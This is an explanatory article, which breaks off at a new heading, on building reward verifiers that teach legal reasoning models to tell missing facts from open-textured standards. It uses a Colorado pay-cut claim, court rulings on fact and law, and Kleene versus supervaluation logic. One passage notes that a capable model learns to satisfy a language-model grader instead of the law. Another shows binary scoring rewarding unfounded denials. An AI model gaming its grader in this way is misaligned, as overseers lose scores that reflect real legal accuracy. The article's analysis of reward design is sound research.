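# Separating missing facts from open-textured law when rewarding legal reasoning models for abstaining

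## The two reasons a legal verdict can come out undetermined

A legal reasoning model is a language model that applies legal rules to the facts of a case. Developers train many such models by having a program check each answer and reward the model based on the result. This works well when every case has a yes-or-no answer. Some cases don't have one yet, either because somebody left out a fact or because the legal standard doesn't settle the matter even with all the facts. A lawyer would ask the client for the missing fact, but would take the unsettled standard to an official who can rule on it. To reward a model for doing the same, a developer needs a checking program that can distinguish these two situations.

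### A worker who quits after a pay cut

An employer cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour. She quits within a week and claims unemployment benefits. The case comes from Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, who worked with Colorado's labour department and its internal guidance for adjudicators, the officials who decide claims. Under that guidance the cut must have been "unreasonable", and the claimant must have objected to it and not accepted the new terms. Simplified, the rule has two conditions:

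eligible = the cut was unreasonable AND the claimant objected

In the first version, the silent-record version, a binding earlier decision has already held a cut like this one unreasonable. The file gives the wages, the date and the employer's budget troubles, but not whether she objected. She is eligible if she objected and ineligible if she did not, and one phone call would settle which.

In the full-record version, there is no earlier decision and the file is complete. The worker objected to the pay cut in writing. The cut applied to everyone in her grade, the employer was losing money, most of her colleagues accepted, and the going local rate is $32 to $38 an hour. (The local rate comes from the original case; the other details are added for illustration.) Two competent adjudicators could read this file and disagree. Her case is helped by the 29% cut to her hourly pay, which left her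 $7 below the bottom of the local range, while the employer can point to its losses and to the colleagues who stayed. Asking for more information would not settle the disagreement, because no facts are missing.

"Undetermined" is the right verdict in both versions, but the right next step differs. When the record omits a needed fact, the next step is a fact request, which names the missing fact and asks for it. When the record is full, the next step is an escalation, which names the open question and refers it to a human with authority to decide it. Both are abstentions, responses that withhold a yes or no. Afane and colleagues draw much the same line between insufficient facts and an unclear rule, but their experiment covers only insufficient facts.

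### How a program checks a legal answer

An encoded statute is a legal rule rewritten as a computer program. The pay-cut rule would become a program with two inputs, "unreasonable" and "objected", and one output, "eligible". Expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s already turned statutes into decision trees with a node for each fact that mattered. Afane and colleagues recount that those systems deferred when a fact was unavailable. The systems worked for bright-line tests such as twenty weeks of employment but failed on vague standards, and experts had to translate every provision by hand.

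Better tools are now available, including Catala, a programming language for statutes that follows the way legislators write, with a general rule and then exceptions. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes how Catala evaluates a provision. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict. If none applies, it returns the general rule's result, provided the rule's condition holds; otherwise it reports an empty result, which points to a gap in the statute. Catala has helped expose a bug in software used by France's family-benefits agency.

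People who translate statutes into code sometimes remove the ambiguity first. SARA, a widely used collection of US tax cases, rests on nine sections of the tax code that researchers translated by hand into the logic language Prolog. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), they first edited the sections to make them unambiguous. This is sensible for a test of calculation, but a model trained on such material encounters little of the doubt about the law that can remain when all the facts are known.

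A verifier is a program that applies an encoded statute to the record, meaning the facts of the case as stated to the model, then compares the result with the model's legal answer and returns a score. Some developers use a second language model instead. In *Unilaw-R1* (2025), for example, a general-purpose model grades each answer for logical consistency, legal validity and agreement with the expected outcome. Such a grader can handle free text, but Heydari and Leowald object that its scores are noisy and that a capable model learns to satisfy the grader rather than the law. A verifier built on code gives the same verdict every time it checks the same answer, but that verdict can be wrong if whoever encoded the statute misread it.

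Reinforcement learning is the step that turns scores into changed behaviour. In one common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to the same case and the verifier scores each. The algorithm then computes how far each answer stands above or below its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The model never receives an explanation of the law. It tends to produce more of whatever the verifier scores highly, so it also learns any errors in the verdict.

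### Where two values fail, and where a third falls short

Many verifiers allow only two verdicts. In *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, the model typically answers a yes-or-no tax question by writing a Prolog program that must end by printing either "Entailment" or "Contradiction". The sample code prints "Entailment" if the program proves the claim and "Contradiction" if it does not, which is harmless when the facts are complete.

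If the record omits whether the worker objected, the same code cannot prove that she did. It therefore cannot prove that she is eligible, and it prints "Contradiction", treating the missing fact as grounds for denial. If the model writes four answers, one saying "not eligible" and three asking whether she objected, the verifier scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the unfounded denial gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each sensible question gets about −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model towards denying claims when facts are missing.

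The full-record version goes wrong earlier, when the encoder has to replace the statute's word "unreasonable" with a threshold. The worker wins if the threshold is 25% and loses if it is 30%, but neither number is in the law. The verifier will report the encoder's choice as if it were the statute, and the reward will teach the model to repeat it. A more careful encoding would not fix this with a two-valued verifier, because the correct verdict is "undetermined" and the verifier can only return a win or a loss.

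The scoring also favours guessing in general. If a guess has probability *p* of matching the verdict, it scores *p* on average, while an abstention scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. Following earlier work on why language models invent things, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) makes the same point about legal citations, where a model that always guesses outscores one that expresses uncertainty.

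A third verdict, "undetermined", removes the bias towards guessing, provided that the trainer rewards abstaining when the verifier returns that verdict. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) does something similar outside law, giving one fixed reward, above zero and at most 1, to any attempt that the model ends by abstaining. If that reward is 0.5 in the two pay-cut cases, asking "Did you object?" and sending the file to an adjudicator each earn 0.5, whether the record is silent or full. A model that always asks a question therefore scores the same as one that picks the right response every time.

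The first model would keep questioning a claimant who has nothing left to add, delaying the referral her case needs. The second would refer cases to adjudicators when one phone call could have supplied the missing fact. The third value cannot correct either habit. A verifier that marks both the missing objection and the disputed "unreasonable" as "unknown" does not record why the verdict is undetermined, so the reward cannot depend on the reason.

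### Open texture

Philosophers call the full-record version "open texture". Friedrich Waismann introduced the term into English in "Verifiability" (1945), where he was writing about empirical words rather than statutes. People have reliable tests for gold, for example, but a substance might pass every test and also give off a new kind of radiation. The word "gold" wasn't defined with that case in mind, and Waismann held that no definition can rule out every such surprise.

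H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car falls within what he called the core of settled meaning, but a toy car or a bicycle falls in the penumbra, where the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the rule applies and a judge has to exercise discretion. The pay cut is closer to Hart's penumbra than to Waismann's strange gold, because a pay cut in a bad year would not have surprised the people who wrote the guidance. They chose a general word and left others to apply it.

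Open texture differs from vagueness and ambiguity. A word is vague when its boundary is unclear even among familiar cases. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, gives the example of whether a man of 5 feet 10 inches is tall, which can stay doubtful even when all the relevant facts are known. A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bank" does. Legal writers often use "open texture" for all three. Heydari and Leowald, for instance, apply it to reasonableness standards and constitutional balancing tests, and also to the statutory ambiguity that Catala reports as a conflict. A broad definition suits a verifier. It counts a term as open-textured when its application to some cases stays unsettled even though every relevant fact is known.

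Requesting more facts is the wrong response to the full-record case even if epistemicism is true. On this philosophical view, words like "tall" and "unreasonable" have exact boundaries that nobody can know. The worker's pay cut would then fall on one side or the other of the boundary of "unreasonable", and open texture would be another kind of ignorance. But neither the claimant nor her employer could supply the missing fact, because nobody can discover where the boundary lies.

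Silk argues that theories of vagueness settle less in law than philosophers have supposed. One example is a skateboard in Hart's park, where vehicles are banned. A judge has reason to allow the skateboard if the council wanted to reduce pollution, and to exclude it if the council wanted to reduce overcrowding. Silk argues that an epistemicist, who believes vague words have hidden sharp boundaries, can accept both results. The designer of a verifier therefore doesn't need to resolve whether such boundaries exist. In practice, the designer can test whether any obtainable fact would fix the answer.

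### What exists and what remains a proposal

At least one existing encoding of statutes allows an open term. *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool for modelling criminal law, gives a vague concept a range of possible meanings instead of one. In its example, the line between robbery and snatch theft depends on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body. The program produces a separate solution for each level of adherence, and later evidence can rule some of them out.

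Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train legal models, mostly rewarding qualities other than abstention. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rewards the share of a model's statute citations that match real provisions. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model for legal and other professional work, trained with rewards for accurate citation and tested on whether it spots missing facts in under-specified legal queries. *LexReward* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each dimension of legal answer quality, so a legal reward can already be split into parts in practice.

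Research on missing facts is further along than research on open-textured law. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to predict which key elements a user's question leaves out, then asks about them. *LexPilot* (2026) tests whether models can ask laypeople useful questions in Chinese civil cases. Even the best performer, Claude Opus 5, asked no acceptable questions across two rounds in about 26% of consultations, although the prompt told it to ask.

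Outside law, two methods reward a useful abstention more than a plain one. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and a further 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes or disturbs a premise in reasoning problems. It gives 1.0 for asking about the gap, 0.6 for an answer conditional on the unknown quantity and 0.3 for plain abstention, and it penalizes invented premises. These rewards rank responses to a missing premise. If applied unchanged to the full-record case, the second scale would give the most for a question to the claimant, which cannot help there.

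Legal work on abstention has also studied gaps in the legal material given to the model. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) remove the passage that answers a question about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and train reward models to prefer an abstention over an answer. One preferred reply in their examples is "The provided context is insufficient to answer this question." A model could give that reply in either pay-cut case without helping the reader decide what to do next. Demir removes the correct court holding from a list of options, and the generative models he tested still picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of those items.

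*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes in a hospital setting. It tests whether models can tell if a medical incident is reportable under Minnesota's rules. In 1,362 of the 5,074 cases, Han and colleagues withhold facts so that the remaining ones fit either outcome, and the model should ask for more information. In another 257, the facts are complete but the policy is silent or contradicts itself, and the model should escalate. Two patient-safety experts reviewed 30 cases of each kind and agreed with the intended cause in 29 of the missing-fact cases and all 30 of the policy cases. The split between asking and escalating carries over to open legal standards like "unreasonable", although a silent policy is not quite the same thing. The benchmark was built to evaluate models, so a trainer would still have to turn its labels into rewards.

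Nobody appears to have trained a legal model with separate rewards for the two causes, one for requesting facts when the record is silent and one for escalating when the record is full. About nine searches of the preprint server arXiv, most limited to 2025 onwards, found no such model. The searches did not cover news or the wider web, so a company could have built one without publishing a preprint. Heydari and Leowald propose a similar verifier, but their design rewards a model for translating law into code, and they have not benchmarked it.

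## How courts separate questions of fact from questions of law

Courts have separated questions of fact from questions of law for centuries. Part of this distinction helps tell a missing fact from an unsettled standard. Courts also use the same terms to settle which judge, jury or official decides a question, but a verifier needs only the first use.

### Three questions inside one claim

To decide the pay-cut claim, an adjudicator has to settle what happened, what the rule means, and whether what happened meets the rule.

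A question of fact is about what happened, such as whether a worker's pay fell to $25 an hour and whether she objected. In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), a bankruptcy case, the US Supreme Court called such facts "basic" or "historical" and described them as "who did what, when or where, how or why".

The meaning of the rule is a question of law. This includes whether "unreasonable" depends on the employer's losses as well as the worker's position, and whether an objection must be in writing. The answers don't depend on the facts of this worker's case, and once a court with authority has given them, they bind later claimants too.

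Whether the facts meet the rule is a question of application, which American courts call a mixed question of law and fact. Even if everyone accepts that the employer's losses count, someone still has to decide whether a 29% cut was unreasonable given those losses and the local labour market.

The silent-record version of the case leaves open a question of fact, whether she objected. The full-record version leaves open a question of application, and may also leave open a question of law if the two adjudicators disagree because only one of them counts the employer's losses.

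### What depends on the label

In a common-law trial with a jury, the judge rules on questions of law and the jury finds the facts. The jury has usually also decided questions of application, that is, whether the facts meet the legal standard. In a negligence trial, the judge tells the jurors that a driver owes other road users reasonable care, and the jurors decide whether this driver took reasonable care. A verdict of "negligent" covers both what the driver did and whether it fell short of that standard, and the jurors need not say which part they found difficult.

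Whether a question is classed as fact or law also determines how closely an appeal court reviews the answer. American appeal courts review questions of law *de novo*, or afresh and without deference. They review a trial judge's findings of fact for clear error, and leave a finding alone unless they are firmly convinced the judge was wrong. For findings by a government agency, the usual standard is "substantial evidence", which requires only evidence that a reasonable mind could accept as adequate to support the finding.

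Suppose an adjudicator rules that the pay cut was reasonable, and a reviewing judge would have ruled the other way on the same file. The worker wins if review is *de novo*, but loses if it is deferential and a reasonable person could have held the adjudicator's view. Because the standard of review can decide the case even when the facts and the rule stay the same, lawyers fight over whether applying a rule to facts is a question of fact or of law. The US Supreme Court has taken up the matter at least five times since the start of 2018.

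### Mixed questions in the US Supreme Court

In *Lakeridge*, a company needed a creditor's consent to its reorganization plan, and an insider's consent did not count. The company's owner was both a creditor and an insider. The owner sold its $2.76 million claim for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon who was in a romantic relationship with a member of the owner's board. Rabkin then consented to the plan. His consent counted if he had bought the claim at arm's length, as though he and the seller were strangers. The bankruptcy judge found that he had, but the company's largest creditor, a bank, wanted the appeal court to decide the question afresh.

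Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, explained that the standard of review for a mixed question depends on whether answering it involves mainly legal or mainly factual work. An appeals court should usually decide the question *de novo* if answering it requires elaborating a broad legal standard in a way that will guide later cases. If the answer depends on the details of one case, the appeals court should usually defer to the judge who heard the witnesses. Deciding whether Rabkin had dealt as a stranger took "precious little" legal work, so the Court deferred to the bankruptcy judge.

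In a concurrence by Justice Sotomayor, four justices cautioned that the Court had taken as given the lower court's test for who counts as an insider, and that a different test might have shifted the balance of legal and factual work. The classification therefore depends partly on how a court has framed the rule. Deciding whether a pay cut is "unreasonable" could be classified either way. A court could call the work legal if it wanted to set out principles for pay cuts in general, or factual if it looked only at one employer's accounts and one worker's wages. Two adjudicators could disagree about the worker's case just as easily under either classification.

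The Court applied the same test in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025). The Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against a claim is in "approximate balance". Joshua Bufkin claimed that his military service had caused post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed the disorder, two found that he did not have it, and a fourth thought he did but acknowledged that others might disagree. The department's appeals board decided that the evidence was not in balance. By seven votes to two, the Court held that this judgment was mainly factual, so a reviewing court should overturn it only for clear error.

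The veterans had compared their question to probable cause, the standard that police must meet before many searches, which appeal courts review *de novo*. The majority gave two reasons for treating the two questions differently. First, probable cause comes from the Constitution, and the Court presumes *de novo* review of constitutional questions, even heavily factual ones. Second, deciding probable cause involves substantial legal work, because courts develop principles about what a reasonable officer could conclude, and police rely on those principles. But weighing one veteran's medical reports gives little guidance for other cases. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, saw no difference between the two standards for this purpose.

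Immigration law shows that the label "fact" or "law" can be a poor match for the nature of the question. One provision lets courts review certain deportation orders only on "constitutional claims or questions of law". In *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), two men deported after drug crimes asked to reopen their cases years after the 90-day deadline. They argued that the deadline should not bar them because a recent court ruling had made their requests possible and they had then acted diligently. One had filed a month after the ruling and the other eight months after. The immigration board found that they had not shown diligence, and the appeals court said it had no power to review that finding because diligence was a question of fact.

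The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two, holding that "questions of law" in this provision includes applying a legal standard to undisputed or established facts. Justice Breyer wrote that otherwise the board could recite the standard correctly and then apply it in a way directly contrary to settled law, and no court could intervene. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the Court had for more than a century recognised questions of law, questions of fact and mixed questions as three separate categories, and that Congress had mentioned only the first. He said courts describe a mixed question as legal or factual when they have to choose between the two, such as when choosing a standard of review or dividing work between judge and jury.

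*Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024) extended the ruling to a standard that depends heavily on the facts. Situ Wilkinson could ask to stay in the country if his removal would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to his seven-year-old son, an American citizen with severe asthma. The immigration judge believed every witness but found that the hardship fell short. The Court held that this conclusion was reviewable as a question of law, even if reviewing it required a court to study the family's circumstances closely. The underlying findings, such as whether Wilkinson was credible and whether his son had a serious medical condition, remained questions of fact that no court could review.

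*Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) shows that courts need not examine such conclusions afresh, though those two decisions might suggest otherwise. Douglas Urias-Orellana sought asylum because a hitman in El Salvador had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the rest of the family. The immigration judge believed him but ruled that what he described did not amount to "persecution". The appeal courts had split over how to review such rulings. Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access*, counted six circuits that reviewed them *de novo* and five that deferred. The Supreme Court cited a decision from each of the six that had applied the deferential standard to the whole inquiry, so even those circuits were inconsistent.

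The Court unanimously held that courts must defer to the agency's application of "persecution" to undisputed facts. The statute makes "administrative findings of fact" conclusive unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to disagree, and the Court read that protection to cover this application as well. Justice Jackson conceded that the question was a mixed one of law and fact, but relied on a 1992 precedent and on what Congress had done since. She dealt briefly with the two earlier immigration cases, writing that whether an issue counts as a "question of law" for jurisdiction "tells us nothing" about how closely a court should review it.

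Applying a standard to agreed facts can count as a "question of law" under one subsection, which lets a court review it, and still receive the deference due to "findings of fact" under another subsection of the same section. Lawyers can accept both labels because they serve different procedural purposes, but a dataset that recorded only the labels would contain a contradiction.

### The English approach

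English judges had met the same difficulty decades earlier, in the House of Lords case *Edwards v. Bairstow* (1955). Two men had profited from buying and selling machinery, and they owed income tax on the profit if the deal was "an adventure in the nature of trade". The tax commissioners, who heard the case first, decided that it was not. Taxpayers and the Revenue could appeal the commissioners' decisions only on a point of law.

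The Lords accepted that the commissioners had drawn an inference of fact, but overturned it, holding that the only reasonable conclusion from the facts found was that the men had been trading. Lord Radcliffe explained that a decision contains an error of law if no one who acted judicially and understood the relevant law could have reached it. Otherwise, the commissioners' answer stands, even if the appeal judges would have preferred another.

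The House of Lords' *Benmax v Austin Motor Company Ltd*, from the same year, concerned whether a patent disclosed an inventive step. No specific fact was in dispute and no witness's honesty was in doubt. One of the judges said that in such a case an appeal court should form its own opinion on the inference to draw, while giving weight to the trial judge's view. Both cases turned on whether known facts met a legal description, but the appeal judges were to decide that for themselves only in *Benmax*, because an appeal in an ordinary civil action could reach findings of fact and the tax appeal could not.

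A verifier can still use Lord Radcliffe's standard from *Edwards*, which divides questions of application by whether the law leaves more than one reasonable answer. The cut in the worker's pay to $25 an hour leaves room for two. If her employer had instead cut it from $35 to $5 to punish her for reporting a theft, no competent adjudicator would call the cut reasonable. Somebody would still have to apply the rule to the facts, but only one answer is reasonable, so a model that escalated the case would waste an official's time.

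### Whether the line marks a real difference

Some scholars think the difference courts have tried to draw between fact and law does not exist. In a mock judicial opinion published in 1987, the law professor Leo Katz recalled an old rule that a plaintiff's complaint should state facts and not legal conclusions. He wrote that nobody had ever been able to tell whether alleging that the defendant "negligently" ran over the plaintiff at a named street corner states a fact or a legal conclusion.

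In "The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction" (2003), Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued that law and fact do not differ in kind, whether one looks at what they are, how people come to know them, or the concepts themselves. What the law requires is also a fact about the world. For example, one can check whether Colorado's guidance asks for an objection by reading a document, just as one can check a wage by reading a payslip. On their view, courts sort questions for practical reasons, such as whether a judge or a jury would handle the matter better, and then write as though each question had already belonged to its category.

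Timothy Endicott argued instead, in "Questions of Law" (1998), that a question of application is a question of law when the law requires a particular answer to it. If the law allows more than one answer, the official may choose among them, and a court shouldn't treat that choice as a legal mistake. This view fits *Edwards* well, but its definition of "question of law" could mislead a programmer. The cut to $5 raises a question of law in Endicott's sense and the cut to $25 does not, so a verifier that escalated every "question of law" would escalate the case the law settles and not the one it leaves open.

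Defenders of the distinction usually accept much of this criticism. In *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), the Supreme Court acknowledged that the line between fact and law has sometimes depended on which judicial actor is better placed to decide. The Court openly reasoned the same way in *Lakeridge*. The bankruptcy judge had heard Rabkin testify and knew the record best, and a fresh decision by three appeal judges would have done little to clarify the law for anyone else. Fresh review is more useful for probable cause, because consistent appeal rulings let the police know in advance what they may do. These practical reasons can justify the line even if there is no deep difference between fact and law.

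The defence seems right as an account of what courts do, and Allen and Pardo could accept most of it. But it raises a problem for a verifier, because if courts draw the line between fact and law to allocate decisions well, there's no reason to expect that line to separate cases where a fact is missing from cases where the standard is unsettled.

### The agreed-facts test

The judges in these cases repeatedly set aside disputes about what happened and looked at what was left, and this part of their practice holds up despite the criticism. A verifier can apply the same step by testing whether two competent people who agreed on everything that happened could still reasonably disagree about the outcome.

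In the silent-record version, the two adjudicators reach the same result once they know whether she objected, so a fact request is the right response. In the full-record version, they agree on everything that happened and still reach different results, so the right response is to escalate. The formal version of the test lets a program run it without two adjudicators by working through every way of filling in the missing facts.

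In this test, "everything that happened" must exclude conclusions that contain the legal standard. If the agreed list includes "the cut was unreasonable", the adjudicators have agreed on the answer and the test can't detect anything. But the list must include facts that people can only infer, such as motive. Two adjudicators might read the same emails and disagree about whether the employer cut pay to save money or to drive the worker out. That is a disagreement about what happened, as was the dispute over Bufkin's diagnosis. More evidence might help resolve such a dispute, and where it can't, burdens of proof determine the outcome.

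This way of drawing the line also answers Allen and Pardo's objection. They may be right that the content of the law is one more fact about the world, but the test leaves that fact off the agreed list because the claimant can't supply it. She can say whether she objected, for example, but not what "unreasonable" means in Colorado law. The designer can therefore leave open whether the content of the law is a fact, just as they can leave open whether vague words have hidden boundaries.

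Facts that courts call "undisputed" can still be incomplete, and a verifier needs to know whether they are complete. *Urias-Orellana* reached the Supreme Court as a case about undisputed facts. Under the standard the family accepted, death threats amount to past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm". The immigration judge observed that Urias-Orellana had submitted no medical, psychiatric or psychological evaluation showing such harm. Nobody disputed his testimony, but the record may still have lacked a fact that bore on the outcome. A model that had the same file while the applicant could still add to it should probably have asked about the effect of the threats before escalating anything.

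The agreed-facts test groups questions of law with questions of application. People who agree on what happened may disagree because they read the rule differently, or because they share a reading but weigh the facts differently. Both disagreements remain when every fact is known, so both lead to an escalation. The difference still matters when writing the escalation, because an agency can answer "Do the employer's losses count?" once for every future claim, while "Was this cut unreasonable, given the losses?" may need a new answer each time.

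### Why a verifier can't copy the labels

Courts commonly treat negligence as a question of fact because juries decide it, and they review the jury's answer with deference. Yet juries can disagree about negligence even when the parties agree on what happened. Suppose a dashboard camera shows a driver going 30 miles an hour in heavy rain when she hits a cyclist, and both sides accept the footage. One jury might find her negligent and another might not, and no further fact would settle the disagreement, because it is about how much care was enough.

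A developer who copied that label into a verifier would mark the case as one of missing facts. The verifier would then reward a model for asking its client, "Were you negligent?", which is as unhelpful as asking the worker whether her pay cut was unreasonable.

A verifier can just as easily mistake a missing fact for a question of law. After *Guerrero-Lasprilla*, a court may call diligence a "question of law" when it decides whether it can hear a case. But the file might omit when the man who waited eight months first heard of the ruling that helped him. If he heard of it in the seventh month, he acted quickly, so the model should ask him for the date. A verifier that took its categories from the court's label would instead reward the model for sending the file to an official, who would have to ask him the same thing.

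The standard of review is more useful than the label "fact" or "law" because it affects what someone encoding the law can infer from a past decision. When a court reviews a question *de novo* and rules that certain facts meet the legal standard, it gives its own answer. When a court reverses under a deferential standard, it holds that no other answer was reasonable. When it affirms under deference, it establishes only that the official's answer was permissible, and the opposite answer may have been permissible too. The courts let the ruling against Urias-Orellana stand because his evidence did not compel a different one. If an encoder entered the case as "threats like these are not persecution", the verifier would mark a contrary answer as wrong, although no court in the case had held that another immigration judge could not have reached it.

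## How a verifier can compute which cause is at work

The agreed-facts test needs two adjudicators who accept the same facts. A program can instead run the test using a list of the ways the missing facts could turn out and a list of the ways a competent official could apply the legal standard. The program tries every combination and checks whether the answer changes with the facts, the standard, or both.

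*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) calls legal indeterminacy "epistemological" if a complete set of facts would remove it, and "ontological" if it would remain even then. The procedure below computes which kind is present. It is reconstructed from standard logic, not taken from the published design of an existing verifier.

### Marking the conditions

The encoder first marks each basic condition in the statute as factual or open-textured. For example, "objected" is factual because the claimant can say whether it happened, while "unreasonable" is open-textured. Encoders need evidence for these marks and can get them wrong, but we will assume for now that the marks are right.

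An open-textured condition still depends on facts. Under the Colorado guidance that Afane and colleagues used, adjudicators should consider the state of the economy, the employer's finances, whether the cut targeted one worker or everyone in her class, and whether similar workers accepted it. The encoder lists these as factual inputs to "unreasonable" but leaves open how they lead to a yes or no.

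A completion, *c*, fills in every missing fact, including any missing inputs of this kind. An admissible reading, *r*, takes a complete set of facts and assigns yes or no to each open-textured term. Admissible readings may differ only where statute, guidance and precedent leave room. Under the same Colorado guidance, for example, losing overtime pay is not unreasonable unless the employer had guaranteed it, so every admissible reading must assign "no" to "unreasonable" for a worker who lost only unguaranteed overtime.

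V(*c*, *r*) is the verdict that the encoded rule gives when *c* supplies the facts and *r* applies the standard. In the pay-cut claim:

V(*c*, *r*) = eligible if *r* counts the cut in *c* as unreasonable AND she objected in *c*; otherwise not eligible

### Comparing the verdicts

The program can now classify the case:

- The case is determined if V(*c*, *r*) is the same for every pair.
- The doubt is factual if V changes between two completions while *r* stays fixed.
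- The doubt is open texture if V changes between two readings while a full record *c* stays fixed.

A case can show both kinds of doubt, but an undetermined case always shows at least one. Suppose V(*c*₁, *r*₁) is "eligible" and V(*c*₂, *r*₂) is "not eligible". If V(*c*₂, *r*₁) is "eligible", then changing only the reading from *r*₁ to *r*₂ changes the answer, so the case shows open texture. If V(*c*₂, *r*₁) is "not eligible", then changing only the facts from *c*₁ to *c*₂ changes the answer, so the case shows factual doubt. This argument works only if every reading gives an answer for every completion, so a reading has to cover all the files that might turn up, not just the current one.

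Two readings are enough to work through the pay-cut claim. Under a pay-only reading, a cut is unreasonable if it leaves the worker below the local pay range. Under a loss-counting reading, a cut is not unreasonable if the employer was losing money and cut everyone in the grade alike. (Both are invented for illustration.)

| Case | Did she object? | Verdict on the pay-only reading | Verdict on the loss-counting reading | Cause of doubt |
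|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent record, with a binding earlier decision | Yes | Eligible | Ruled out by the decision | Factual |
| | No | Not eligible | Ruled out by the decision | |
| Full record, no earlier decision | Yes | Eligible | Not eligible | Open texture |
| Objection missing, no earlier decision | Yes | Eligible | Not eligible | Both |
| | No | Not eligible | Not eligible | |
| File shows that she did not object, no earlier decision | No | Not eligible | Not eligible | None: determined |

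In the silent-record version, only one reading is left, and the verdict under it is "yes" or "no" depending on how the missing fact is filled in. In the full-record version, there is only one completion of the facts, and the two readings give different verdicts. When the objection is missing from the record and there is no earlier decision, the verdict varies with both the completion and the reading, which raises the separate problem of what a model should do first.

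The last row shows that an open-textured term does not always make a case open-textured. "Unreasonable" is as unsettled there as in the full-record version, but a worker who never objected loses on either reading, so the model should answer rather than abstain.

Checking V therefore gives fewer abstentions than the rule used by Afane and colleagues, which returns "inconclusive" if the facts do not adequately support every legal requirement. Suppose the worker in the last row admits that she never objected, and the file also omits the employer's finances. "Unreasonable" then lacks support, so their rule returns "inconclusive". But her claim would fail whatever the finances showed, so a verifier that used this rule would reward a pointless request for the accounts.

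The marks affect only which cause the program reports. If an encoder wrongly marks "unreasonable" as factual, the program treats "the cut was unreasonable" and "the cut was not unreasonable" as two ways to complete a record that is already full. It still correctly returns "undetermined", but it attributes the doubt to missing facts. The reward would then teach a model to ask the claimant whether her own pay cut was unreasonable.

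The list of readings is harder to produce than the list of completions. One source of readings is disagreement between people or programs that have encoded the same law. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares two formalizations of a provision by looking for fact patterns on which their results differ. Its instructions require a short factual story for each divergence, with no legal conclusions such as "the clause is unfair", so the story works like the agreed list in the agreed-facts test. They also require classifying the disagreement, and reserve the label "legal_ambiguity" for text that a reasonable legal expert could read either way. A divergence with that label is a case where V changes with *r* while *c* stays fixed, whereas an unlabeled one might only reflect a mistake in the code.

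### Kleene's tables and checking every completion

Trying every combination can take a long time. A quicker method uses the logician Stephen Kleene's "strong" truth tables, which have a third value, undetermined, for statements not established as either true or false. In these tables, "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise undetermined. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise undetermined. The negation of an undetermined statement is undetermined. A program can work through a whole statute this way in one pass, without filling in the missing facts.

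The trouble comes when the same unknown appears twice. Imagine a provision on appeals in which paragraph (a) gives a hearing to claimants who objected to a pay cut, and paragraph (b) gives a hearing to claimants who did not:

hearing = objected OR NOT objected

The file does not show whether she objected. Kleene's tables make both "objected" and "NOT objected" undetermined, so they make the hearing undetermined too. Checking every completion shows that the case is determined. The verdict is "yes" either way, because she gets a hearing under (a) if she objected and under (b) if she didn't.

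A verifier built on Kleene's tables would reward a model for asking whether she objected and mark the correct answer, "yes, she gets a hearing", as wrong. The same can happen with an open-textured term. If one paragraph grants a hearing when the cut was unreasonable and another grants one when it was not, Kleene's tables return "undetermined", and the model learns to send an official a question whose answer doesn't affect the result.

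Philosophers call the more thorough method supervaluation. Bas van Fraassen introduced it in the 1960s, and Kit Fine later applied it to vagueness. On this approach, a vague statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its words precise. The test on V replaces these ways of making words precise with admissible readings and adds completions for the missing facts.

Kleene's tables err only by abstaining needlessly. When they return "yes" or "no", the known facts already force that answer, so every completion agrees. If each unknown appears only once in the rule and the unknowns can vary independently, the two methods always agree, as they do for "unreasonable AND objected". But statutes often repeat conditions, since an exception may depend on the same fact as the general rule. A sensible program would run Kleene's tables first and check the completions only when the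 tables return "undetermined".

Databases use Kleene's rules on a large scale. *No More Nulls!* (2023) explains that SQL, the standard database language, applies them to formulas whose parts can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and warns that the surprising results can cause subtle bugs. Researchers have tried to replace this with a possible-worlds approach, which treats a database with gaps as a set of possible complete databases and accepts an answer only if it holds in all of them. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) cites a comparison that found SQL neither sound nor complete by that standard, meaning that it can return answers that are not certain and miss answers that are. Kleene's tables also miss a certain answer in the hearing example. SQL has the further fault of returning uncertain answers, because it drops rows whose condition is "unknown" and can then treat them as absent.

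Critics of supervaluation find it odd that "A or not A" can be true when neither half is settled. This is harmless for missing facts, since she either objected or she didn't. But the encoder has to decide what counts as the verdict. If the official must state which paragraph the hearing falls under, "hearing under (a)" and "hearing under (b)" are different verdicts, so V changes with *c* and asking whether she objected is useful.

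### Finding the facts that would settle the case

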